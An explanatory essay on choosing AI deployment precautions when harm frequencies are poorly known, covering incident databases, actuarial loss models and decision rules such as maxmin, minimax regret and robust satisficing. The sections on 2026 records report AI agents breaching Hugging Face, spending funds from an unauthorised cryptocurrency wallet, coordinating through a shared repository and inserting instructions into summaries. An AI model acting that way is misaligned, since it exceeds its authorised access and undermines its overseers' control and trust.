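# Decisions about AI risk when the frequency of harmful events is poorly known

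## What makes the frequency of harmful AI events hard to know

Companies that release AI systems, governments that regulate them and insurers that cover them have to decide how much precaution is justified. That depends on how often a system will do serious harm and how large the harm will be. Decades of insurance claims supply both numbers for older hazards such as road accidents and house fires. The records for AI are short, and the systems change so quickly that last year's records may concern products nobody uses any more. Decision theory, statistics and actuarial science offer methods for choosing when the options are fairly clear but the probabilities are poorly known.

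### Frequency, severity and total loss

A harmful event is one in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as when someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice or an agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) wipes a company's files. An incident is an event that someone has entered in a database or reported to an authority. Many harmful events go unreported, and some incidents turn out to have harmed nobody.

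Exposure is the amount of use during which harmful events could have happened. Its unit can be a query, a mile driven or a system-year, which is one AI system operating for one year. Frequency is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and severity is how much harm an event causes.

Actuaries put these quantities together in a simple model. Let N be the number of harmful events in a period, and X₁, X₂ and so on their sizes. The total loss is

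S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where both the number of terms and the size of each are random. If the sizes share one distribution and do not depend on each other or on N, the average total is the average number of events times the average size, E[S] = E[N] × E[X], and E[N] is frequency times exposure. Take 200 systems that run for a year with a frequency of 0.01 harmful events per system-year, and let every event cost $5 million. The operator should expect two events and a loss of $10 million.

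Actual losses will vary around that figure. Actuaries often model N with a Poisson distribution, which fits events that occur singly and independently at a constant rate. That assumption is doubtful for systems that share a model, because one flaw can set off a cluster of events. With a Poisson distribution, the variance of the total loss is E[N] × E[X²], here 2 × 25 = 50, so the standard deviation is about $7 million.

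Now suppose the operator does not know the frequency, and thinks 0.002 and 0.018 equally likely. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the expected number of events is now either 0.4 or 3.6, which adds 1.6² × 25 = 64 to the variance, more than chance contributed. With 20,000 systems instead of 200, the scatter due to chance shrinks from 71% of the expected loss to 7%, because good and bad luck average out. The scatter due to not knowing the frequency stays at 80%, because any error in the rate affects every system at once.

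### An unknown rate, an unknown shape, an incomplete list

In that calculation, the operator lacked one number and trusted the rest of the model. This is the mildest form of ignorance, and more exposure removes it as long as the rate stays constant.

Not knowing the shape of the distribution of severity is worse. Suppose two analysts agree that one harmful event in a hundred costs more than $10 million. One assumes that severity has an exponential tail, which puts the chance of a loss above $100 million at 1 in 10²⁰. The other assumes a power law with exponent 1.5, which puts the same chance at about 1 in 3,000. They can hardly learn who is right from a record made up almost entirely of losses below $10 million.

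The worst problem is that the list of possible events is incomplete, because the sum S has terms only for the kinds of event that somebody has thought of. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting AI harms to government, classifies a model's behaviour in a sensitive setting as a known unknown, and novel capabilities or unforeseen uses as unknown unknowns. Developers accept the point. Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, however much it was tested beforehand. In one case that OpenAI published in September 2026, models in separate training samples used an internal software repository as a message board, swapping requests while they searched for missing files, according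 to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Few risk registers are likely to have included such an event. There are methods for imagining events before they happen, but nobody can show that the resulting list is complete.

The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Risk is chance that one can measure, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting outcomes in a large group of similar cases. In Knight's example, a champagne producer knows from experience roughly what proportion of bottles will burst, and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty applies when a case is too unlike others to belong to any such group. Decision theorists now often speak of ambiguity, which means not knowing which of several probability distributions is correct.

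Many Bayesian statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that a person can always state odds at which they would bet, and that those odds are a probability like any other. Even if they are right, the 200 systems show why the distinction matters in practice. An operator who has counted thousands of events and one who has averaged two guesses can both state a frequency of 0.01, but the second faces a much wider spread of losses, which running more systems will not reduce. Whether harmful AI events are a matter of risk or uncertainty depends on whether anyone can assemble a group of similar cases and count the harmful events in it. Several organisations have tried to count them.

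### What the databases count

The best known of these records is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to index. The highest incident number on its front page in mid-November 2026 was 1828. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the editors' working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the definition includes near harms, the database has an entry for self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights.

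A second project, the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, uses a language model to sort the reports in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. Because both projects rely on the same reports, finding a trend in both does not confirm it independently. In the Tracker's classification, about half of the reported incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. A hospital can therefore learn little from these reports about how often a diagnostic model will fail.

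The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to scan the news. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 "incidents & hazards", roughly ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. The total had risen by some 800 in five or six weeks, from about 18,100 in early October. The monitor reaches such totals by counting a wide range of news. Entries from a couple of days in November, each adding one to the total, include Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes (which the professor later recovered), 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, Norway's limits on new data centres, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese optical components, and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years.

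None of these totals is a frequency. Any count C is a product,

C = λ × E × r

where λ is the frequency, E the exposure and r the share of harmful events that the record captures. (The formula is generous, since it leaves out entries that do not belong there at all.) Someone who has only C cannot recover λ.

The AI Incident Database logged 101 new incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), 108 in the next three months (Atherton, 2026, February *AI Incident Roundup*), and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, August *AI Incident Roundup*). By subtraction, it logged 109 from February to April 2026, so the count rose by 36% in the following quarter. That rise fits equally well with AI systems becoming 36% more dangerous per use, with an unchanged frequency of harm per use and 36% more use, or with a frequency that halved while use grew 2.7 times.

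Part of the quarter's increase is publicly known to come from r. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, and they account for over a third of the quarter's increase. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what editors researched and should not be read as measures of how often harm occurred in a place or period. Some incidents are also added long after they happen. The summer batch, for example, includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Yearly totals therefore keep changing after the year is over, as Our World in Data notes beside its chart *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

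The database's editors depend on journalists. Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports and cites it for a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. A rise in reports can reflect more harm, more press interest, or both. A harmful event is unlikely to enter the database if no newspaper covers it, perhaps because the victim never learned that an algorithm was involved or because the company settled quietly.

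Exposure is the larger gap, since none of the three projects has a figure for it. The OECD monitor shows incidents as a share of all news about AI, and that share has fallen, but the denominator measures news coverage rather than use. The companies that run the models could count queries and agent-hours. Gailmard and colleagues describe regulators as badly placed to get such information because it is protected by trade secrecy. They propose making reporting compulsory for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary for the rest. They argue that a broad or vague duty would discourage some reporters and flood the system with poor reports from others. Their proposal would probably raise r where it matters most, but E would remain unknown unless the reports included figures for use.

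The frequency of harmful events also depends on what counts as one event, which can be unclear. Paeth and colleagues use the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials to wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into care. The affair could be counted as one event or as thousands. Chatbots raise the same difficulty, because a small probability of a false answer, spread over millions of users, yields thousands of nearly identical harms. The database can file these as variants of one incident, which is sensible for cataloguing but makes it harder to estimate a rate. Some harms can't be divided into events at all, such as those from a recommendation system that slightly deepens inequality for everybody.

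The severity of harmful events is hardly better known than their frequency. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports of 10 incidents and rated the harm in each on ten scales. Their agreement was 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random scoring would produce. The sample was small and incomplete reports contributed to the disagreement, but both reviewers had the same reports and instructions. The tracker now has 13 scales, set out in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, and leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

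These problems matter more because AI systems keep changing, and a biased count reliably shows a trend only if the bias stays constant. Developers replace their models every few months, and downstream firms fine-tune them, which can unintentionally weaken safety features. A system-year in 2026 therefore isn't equivalent to one in 2024.

### Two records from 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models did things that their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. It had set up a page for these disclosures after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 cases dated from May or June and that OpenAI often found or disclosed them months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers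 had not given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and made a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September.

The 19 cases do not give a rate, because OpenAI has not said how many training runs, evaluations or agent-hours they came from. The count is also selective. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of 16 September, sets up a voluntary scheme in which the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Repeat instances of a familiar failure would rank low by those criteria, although an estimate of frequency has to count them. A single published case can also cover many occurrences. IT-Online mentions one that covers 27 separate summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment”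 incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said that the reports are no evidence of how often misalignment occurs, and the company acknowledged some episodes only after outsiders had made them public.

Other counts of similar behaviour are at least a thousand times larger. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of such cases at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Neither figure is a count of harmful events, and the two need not conflict, because the smaller covers a hand-picked selection of cases while the larger seems to include every flagged misstep, however trivial.

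Future counts from OpenAI will be hard to compare even with these. Forlini reports that the company responded to the cases by cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and by extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. Cutting off the internet should lower λ, while wider monitoring should raise r. If the company publishes 30 cases next year, or five, outsiders won't be able to tell which change was responsible.

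Japan's data on breaches are much cleaner. Companies there must report a breach of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, so r should be fairly high. The number of Japanese companies barely changes from month to month, so exposure is roughly constant. *Double Trouble*, a 2026 article on Nippon.com, reports that notifications of unauthorised access rose from fewer than 200 a month between April and June to 830 in the first 16 days of October. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives 212 for July, 235 for August and 303 for September. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

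Since the total from 1 April to 16 October was 2,094, the three spring months must have had 514 reports, or about 5.6 a day. The October pace was 52 a day, nine times as fast. An analyst who had fitted a Poisson model to the spring reports would have forecast about 90 for those 16 days in October, give or take 10. An analyst who had noticed the rise and assumed that September's 29% growth would continue would have forecast about 200. The commission's broader total, which covers breaches of every kind, would still have looked reassuring in July. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports that the cabinet adopted a report that month showing a fall from 21,007 to 19,417 in the fiscal year to March 2026.

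More data from the spring would not have helped, because it would only have made the estimate of the spring rate more precise, and the rate then changed. *Double Trouble* attributes the surge largely to attackers' use of AI tools, which are good at probing systems for weaknesses. That is plausible, but the commission counts breaches, and how many of the 830 involved AI is a matter of opinion. There may also have been fewer than 830 separate attacks, since one attack on a cloud provider can oblige many of its customers to report. The MM Research Institute in Japan counted 193 cyber incidents in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times*, which cites the FT. The commission's figures show a fivefold increase in the daily pace over the same interval. There was clearly a surge, but the estimate of its size depends on which count is used.

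### The deployment example

An invented example shows how much of this ignorance matters to a decision. A company has an AI system ready to run for one year, and p is the probability that the system, without extra protection, causes a harmful event in that year. For rare events, p nearly equals the frequency per system-year. For example, a Poisson frequency of 0.07 gives a p of 0.068. Payoffs are in millions of dollars.

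Release earns the company 10, but the company loses 1000 if the harmful event happens, which has probability p. The expected payoff is therefore 10 − 1000p. Safeguard adds a protective layer to the same release, which costs 3 and stops nine in ten harmful events. This reduces the probability of an event to p/10, so the expected payoff is 10 − 3 − 1000(p/10) = 7 − 100p. Withhold has a payoff of 0 whatever p is.

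Release beats Safeguard when 10 − 1000p > 7 − 100p, which means p < 1/300, or about 0.0033. Safeguard beats Withhold when 7 − 100p > 0, which means p < 0.07. Release also beats Withhold when p < 0.01, but this threshold doesn't affect the choice because Safeguard is much better than both at p = 0.01.

| p | Release | Safeguard | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 6.9 | 0 | Release |
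| 1/300 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | Release or Safeguard |
| 0.01 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Safeguard |
| 0.07 | −60 | 0 | 0 | Safeguard or Withhold |
| 0.1 | −90 | −3 | 0 | Withhold |

The example makes the company's decision easier by fixing the loss at exactly 1000, allowing at most one event, and assuming that the safeguard works nine times in ten. Only p is unknown, and a rough estimate of it can be enough, because Safeguard is the best choice for any p between 1/300 and 0.07, and the top of that range is 21 times the bottom.

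The decision is hard when the evidence doesn't show which side of a break-even point p is on, or when p moves across one. Suppose the company has good evidence that p is 0.001 and chooses Release. If p then rises as fast as Japan's breach reports did between spring and October, it reaches about 0.009. Release then has an expected payoff of 0.8 and Safeguard has one of 6.1. Release was the right choice in the spring, but by autumn it costs the company more than $5 million a year in expectation.

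## Rules for choosing when a probability is known only as a range

Suppose the company in the deployment example knows only that p, the yearly probability of a harmful event, lies between 0 and 0.1. A short record can easily leave a range that wide. Release is the best choice at the bottom of the range, Safeguard in the middle and Withhold at the top.

Decision theorists agree that the first step is to rule out any option that another dominates. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. This step would settle the choice if the company could narrow the range of p, because Safeguard dominates Withhold if p is certainly below 0.07 and dominates Release if p is certainly above 1/300. But when p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, no option dominates another.

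*Objective and Subjective Rationality* examines choice with several priors, which are probability distributions held before seeing new evidence. It calls a choice objectively rational only if every prior in the set supports it. By that standard the company has no grounds for preferring any option to another, but it still has to choose one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, hold that a way of choosing among undominated options can be reasonable but not optimal. Several candidate rules exist, and they recommend different options for this company.

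### One prior, and Ellsberg's urn

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The decision-maker gives each possible state of the world s a probability π(s), gives each outcome a utility u, and picks the option f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ π(s) × u(f(s))

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the rule its most influential defence in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He wrote down axioms about preferences between options, without assuming that people have probabilities in their heads, and proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution. Gilboa (1987) states this result in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, then rejects one of the axioms. The rule is attractive because a person with no data can still use it, and because each axiom looks hard to fault.

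Gilboa rejects an axiom called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options give the same result when some event occurs, that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, changing it from a loss to a prize for both options should not change which one is preferred.

If the company's utility equals money, each option's payoff is linear in p, so only the mean of the prior matters. Suppose the staff are 98% sure that the system is harmless (p = 0) and give the remaining 2% to p = 0.1. The mean is then 0.002, and the company releases because the expected payoff is 8 for Release and 6.8 for Safeguard. If the staff had said 4% instead of 2%, the mean would be 0.004 and Safeguard would have the higher expected payoff, 6.6 against 6. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let the staff defend 2% over 4%, or the reverse.

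Having no opinion does not avoid this problem. The principle of insufficient reason is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how one lists them. Spreading belief evenly over p from 0 to 0.1 gives a mean of 0.05, while spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million to 0.1, gives about 0.009. Both means happen to favour Safeguard here.

Daniel Ellsberg (1961) attacked the sure-thing principle with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn. Most people would rather win $10 if the ball is black than if it is red. But most would also rather win $10 if it is red or yellow than if it is black or yellow, because they know that 60 balls are red or yellow.

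No probability distribution fits both answers. Choosing black in the first pair implies that black is more likely than red. The second pair only adds yellow to both sides, so choosing red or yellow implies that red is more likely than black. The answers also break the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs differ only in what yellow pays, and within each pair yellow pays the same on both bets. People seem to dislike betting on unknown odds as such, which economists call ambiguity aversion. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) reports that this aversion appears in a wide variety of settings.

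### Judging options by their worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, offered a rule that permits Ellsberg's answers. The decision-maker has a set C of priors instead of one, works out each option's expected utility under every prior in C, and judges the option by the lowest figure:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

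In Ellsberg's urn, C contains every distribution in which black has probability 1/3 and red has anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black has an expected value of $3.33 under every distribution in C, while a bet on red is worth nothing in the worst case. A bet on black or yellow is worth $3.33 in the worst case, and a bet on red or yellow is worth $6.67 under every distribution. Picking the bet with the higher worst-case value therefore means choosing black over red, and red or yellow over black or yellow, which is what people choose.

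Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had derived expected utility. They kept the axioms that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every case. They replaced the usual independence axiom, of which the sure-thing principle is a version, with a weaker one. Under the weaker axiom, someone who prefers f to g still prefers it after both are mixed with the same sure outcome, but the preference may change if both are mixed with something uncertain. This leaves room for hedging. For example, a bet on red and a bet on yellow are each ambiguous, but half a stake on each pays a known amount unless the ball is black. Their uncertainty-aversion axiom says that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Anyone who satisfies all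 the axioms behaves as if they had a set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across that set.

The practical case for maxmin is that if the set of priors contains the truth, the company's expected payoff cannot be lower than the minimum it has calculated. Here the worst cases all lie at p = 0.1, where the expected payoff is −90 for Release, −3 for Safeguard and 0 for Withhold, so the company withholds. By rejecting Safeguard, it gives up an expected payoff that might be as high as 7 to avoid an expected loss of at most 3.

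Farber calls maxmin too crude when precaution is expensive, and describes a less pessimistic variant called α-maxmin. It scores each option as α times its worst expected payoff plus (1 − α) times its best, so a company also considers the gains it might miss. Release then scores 10 − 100α, Safeguard 7 − 10α and Withhold 0. The company chooses Safeguard for any α between 1/30 and 0.7. It withholds, as it would under maxmin, only if it is pessimistic enough to set α above 0.7.

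Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed a rule that uses the whole set of priors instead of its extremes. The decision-maker attaches a weight μ(P) to each distribution P that might be right, and passes each expected utility through a curve φ before averaging:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, bad expected results count for more than good ones, and the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity. A very sharp bend brings the rule close to maxmin. Economists call this model smooth ambiguity. Its advantage is that it separates what someone believes (the weights) from how much they mind not knowing (the bend), which maxmin combines in the set C.

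Suppose the same staff as before are 98% sure that p = 0 and give 2% to p = 0.1, and that φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. Each option can be valued at the sure payoff that would be just as good. With a = 0.005, Release is worth 7.4 and Safeguard 6.8, so the company releases. With a = 0.1, Release falls to −50.9 and Safeguard only to 6.7, so the company chooses Safeguard. With a = 1.5, Safeguard falls to −0.4 and the company withholds. The same beliefs can therefore lead to any of the three choices, depending on a, and the theory gives no way to determine the correct a. Farber makes a different objection, that the decision-maker must put numerical weights on the distributions, which may be impossible when uncertainty is deep.

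### The argument over whether ambiguity aversion is rational

People make Ellsberg's choices, but that doesn't show that a company or a regulator should. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published the next year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, that nobody should. They consider a choice rational if the person still stands by it after someone has explained its implications. They say Ellsberg's choices look fine until the person receives information partway through.

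Suppose that after the draw, but before betting, the bettor learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the bettor bets on black or red and wins $10 if correct. A yellow ball pays nothing in game A and $10 in game B. Now consider three premises.

1. The bettor has Ellsberg's preferences, and so plans to bet on black in game A and on red in game B.
2. Once yellow is ruled out, what yellow would have paid is irrelevant. The two games are then identical, and the bettor makes the same choice in both. (The usual name is consequentialism.)
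3. The bettor carries out the plan. (This is dynamic consistency.)

The three premises cannot all hold, because the plan is to bet on different colours in the two games. Someone who obeys the sure-thing principle avoids this conflict, since the principle rules out premise 1. A maxmin bettor who updates every prior on the news faces it in game B. Given that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3, so the bettor switches from red to black.

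Al-Najjar and Weinstein then consider how a bettor might deal with this switch. A naive bettor, who doesn't foresee it, will pay a small fee to play, planning to bet on red, but will then switch to a bet on black or yellow. This choice is dominated, because the same bet was available without the fee. A sophisticated bettor foresees the switch and prefers not to hear the news. Betting on red without the news is worth $6.67, while hearing it leads to a bet that is worth $3.33 when valued beforehand, so this bettor would pay up to $3.33 to avoid hearing it.

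A bettor could also stick to the plan by discarding any priors that would lead them to abandon it. But then money already spent affects the choice, which most economics courses teach students not to allow. Suppose the bettor starts in game A and is offered a payoff of $10 on yellow for a fee. The offer is worth taking at any fee below $3.33. Someone who paid $3 then bets on red, while someone who turned down the offer at $4 bets on black, although both have heard the same news and face the same two bets.

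In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts nearly all of these facts but denies that they are embarrassing. He argues that a theorist can have any two of unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but not all three. He agrees that the naive bettor is irrational, but not that the sophisticated one is averse to information. The sophisticated bettor gives up the news to commit to a later choice that fits today's preferences, much as a smoker might throw away the cigarettes. If the bettor could sign up to a binding plan, information could never hurt, because the bettor could always choose a plan that doesn't depend on it.

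Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the comparison with smoking. They say that a person can drop a method of making decisions on seeing where it leads, unlike a craving, which is a fact about the body. Siniscalchi answers that the preferences in question are those that remain after the person has reconsidered, so there is nothing left to drop. This shows that the sophisticated bettor is coherent, but it gives an organisation choosing its procedures from scratch little reason to adopt the method. A company that pays to avoid a free safety test, because it distrusts what it would decide afterwards, would do better to change how it decides.

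Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, disputes premise 3. Betting on red in game B is a plan for "not yellow" only if the bettor expects to hear just whether the ball is yellow. Someone who thinks they may hear something else, or nothing, is planning for several contingencies, and their choice after one message need not match the choice they made beforehand. Hill proves that ambiguity aversion is compatible with dynamic consistency when the latter is defined by the contingencies a person actually has in mind. Hill also proves that an ambiguity-averse person who is dynamically consistent in this sense turns down information only when accepting it would compromise other information they were expecting.

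This argument helps least in the cases that matter here, because a company that commissions a safety test usually knows the possible results. Hill's own theorem implies that a person who foresees exactly those results can be consistent only if their set of priors has a restricted form, and in the urn example that form rules out Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find such restrictions unsatisfying, since they think a theory of rational choice should give a rule for responding to whatever information arrives.

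*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, another reply, argues that many of the criticisms miss more recent models, and that Ellsberg's urn examples are a poor way to learn why sensible people care about ambiguity. Farber offers one reason to care, which is that two models that disagree completely may both be wrong, just as the urn may hold balls of a colour no one listed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead think that people have learned to distrust bets offered by someone who might know more or might rig the odds, and that they carry this habit into laboratories where it makes no sense. They accept that caution is rational when an opponent can shift the odds, which is a sizeable exception for AI because attackers look for the uses in which a system fails.

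Their *Rejoinder* (2009) also concedes that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable. The case against ambiguity aversion therefore shows that someone with a single prior can plan consistently, but it doesn't help the company decide whether the mean of that prior should be 0.002 or 0.05.

### Regret, and what a trial is worth

Al-Najjar and Weinstein expressly leave one rival out of their attack. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an option c, if the true probability is p, is the gap between its payoff w(c, p) and the best payoff available at that p. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

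R(c) = max over p of [ max over d of w(d, p) − w(c, p) ]

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maxmin, although the two agree only in special cases, and this is not one of them. Withhold's largest regret is 10, at p = 0, where Release would have earned 10. Release's largest regret is 90, at p = 0.1. Safeguard has a regret of 3 at both ends of the range (it earns 7 where 10 was possible, and loses 3 where 0 was possible) and less in between. The company therefore chooses Safeguard, because its largest regret is the smallest. The rule is appealing because it counts a missed benefit as a loss. Economists have used it for climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites an application by Iverson that covers disagreement about how sensitive the climate is, how much damage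 warming does, and how to weigh growth against the environment.

The two rules differ further once the company can learn. Suppose it can run 100 independent trials in a sandbox, each with the same chance p of a failure that harms nobody. If the set of priors includes certainty that p = 0.1, the trials are worthless under maxmin. Even a run with no failures has a chance of about 1 in 38,000 when p = 0.1, so any plan that deploys the system after some result has a small expected loss in that worst case. Always withholding the system has none, so the company withholds it whatever the trials show. It could avoid this by excluding values of p that fit the data badly, but it would need a cut-off, which maxmin does not supply.

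The trials are useful under minimax regret. If the company releases after no failures, uses the safeguard after one to four, and withholds after five or more, its largest expected regret is about 2.4, compared with 3 without trials. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) reports the same contrast in a general model of learning, where minimax regret prevents the outcomes, typical of maxmin, in which a decision-maker never learns anything.

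A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose the company has a fourth option, which is to hold the system back and spend 20 on a defensive product that will bring in 400 if a rival's identical system causes a harmful event. The expected payoff is 400p − 20, which is −20 at p = 0 and 20 at p = 0.1. The best available payoff at p = 0.1 is now 20 instead of 0, so the largest regret rises to 23 for Safeguard and 20 for Withhold, while the new product's is 30. The company now chooses Withhold over Safeguard, although it doesn't want the product and the payoffs of the other options haven't changed. Whoever decides which options to list therefore has some control over the result.

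### Good enough across many futures

Many organisations don't want the best payoff so much as one that is good enough, such as enough capital to stay solvent or a failure rate below a licence condition. Robust satisficing builds on this. In the version called info-gap theory, due to the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the company starts from a best estimate p̃ and considers wider and wider ranges around it, from p̃ − h to p̃ + h. For a required payoff r, an option's robustness is

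ĥ(c, r) = the largest h for which w(c, p) ≥ r at every p within h of p̃

and the company picks the option with the greatest robustness. It doesn't have to say how wrong the estimate might be, only what result it needs.

If the estimate of p is 0.01 and the company requires a payoff of at least 2, it chooses Safeguard. Safeguard pays at least 2 as long as p is no more than 0.05, which is 0.04 above the estimate, so its robustness is 0.04. Release meets the requirement only if p is no more than 0.008, which is below the estimate, and Withhold never pays 2. If the company only needs to avoid a loss, it chooses Withhold, which avoids one at any p, whereas Safeguard loses money if p is above 0.07. If the owners insist on a payoff of 8, only Release can meet the requirement, and only if p is below 0.002. Setting the requirement too high can therefore lead a company to choose the riskiest option.

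The definition still includes a worst-case calculation, since the option must meet the requirement at every p in the range. The starting estimate doesn't affect which qualifying option ranks first here, because p is the only unknown and payoffs only fall as it rises. It can affect the ranking when there are several unknowns, and being robust around a badly wrong estimate isn't worth much.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND turned similar ideas into a procedure called robust decision making. According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the procedure aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts run a few candidate plans through a model under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions that make a plan fail, and revise the plan to cope with them. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine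 robust satisficing as the norm for choosing a plan after such an analysis.

A small version for the company might vary three things: p from 0.01 to 0.1 in ten steps, the share of harmful events that get past the safeguard (10%, 30% or 50%), and the loss from an event (500, 1000 or 2000). Of the resulting 90 futures, Release avoids an expected loss in 9 and Safeguard in 30. Safeguard avoids an expected loss in 20 of the 30 futures where 10% of events get through, but in only 3 of the 30 where half do. So perhaps the company should have been testing the safeguard instead of worrying about p. A revised plan might be to deploy with the safeguard, plant some test failures to see how many it catches, and withdraw the system if it misses more than an agreed share.

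The count of 30 out of 90 would change if the analyst added more steps at low values of p, so it is not a probability. Anyone who treats it as a score implicitly assumes a prior that gives every future equal weight.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha proposes robust decision making for the policies that set out what AI developers will do as their models become more capable. These policies contain clear triggers for holding a model back, but Mengesha thinks they concentrate on prevention and include too little about what happens when prevention fails. Planning around a forecast leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence. People who disagree about probabilities can still tell each other what they would do if a given event happened.

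The paper therefore suggests a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and with what resources. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. According to Mengesha, current policies don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. A firm might also post a bond that it would lose if its trigger were met and it did nothing.

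This approach uses the least quantitative part of robust decision making. Its weak points are its library and its triggers. The library can hold only scenarios that somebody has thought of, and Mengesha acknowledges that false alarms erode credibility and missed alarms let harm build up. Quantitative work seems to be at an early stage. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post that takes up Mengesha's case, describes existing models of AI scenarios as mostly strategic and much more illustrative than comprehensive.

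### Does the range conceal a probability?

The company's choice depends on which rule it adopts and on what it feeds into the rule.

| Rule and input | Measure | Release | Safeguard | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, mean p of 0.002 | Expected payoff | 8 | 6.8 | 0 | Release |
| Maxmin, p from 0 to 0.1 | Worst expected payoff | −90 | −3 | 0 | Withhold |
| Smooth ambiguity, 98% and 2%, a = 0.1 | Equivalent sure payoff | −50.9 | 6.7 | 0 | Safeguard |
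| Minimax regret, p from 0 to 0.1 | Largest regret | 90 | 3 | 10 | Safeguard |
| Satisficing, payoff of at least 2 | Highest p tolerated | 0.008 | 0.05 | None | Safeguard |
| Satisficing, payoff of at least 0 | Highest p tolerated | 0.01 | 0.07 | Any | Withhold |

A Bayesian will object that the rules without a prior still rely on a judgement about probability, because somebody had to decide that p could be 0.1 but not 0.2. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notices the same puzzle in the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to apply maxmin only to realistic threats, since dismissing a threat as unrealistic is also a judgement about how likely it is.

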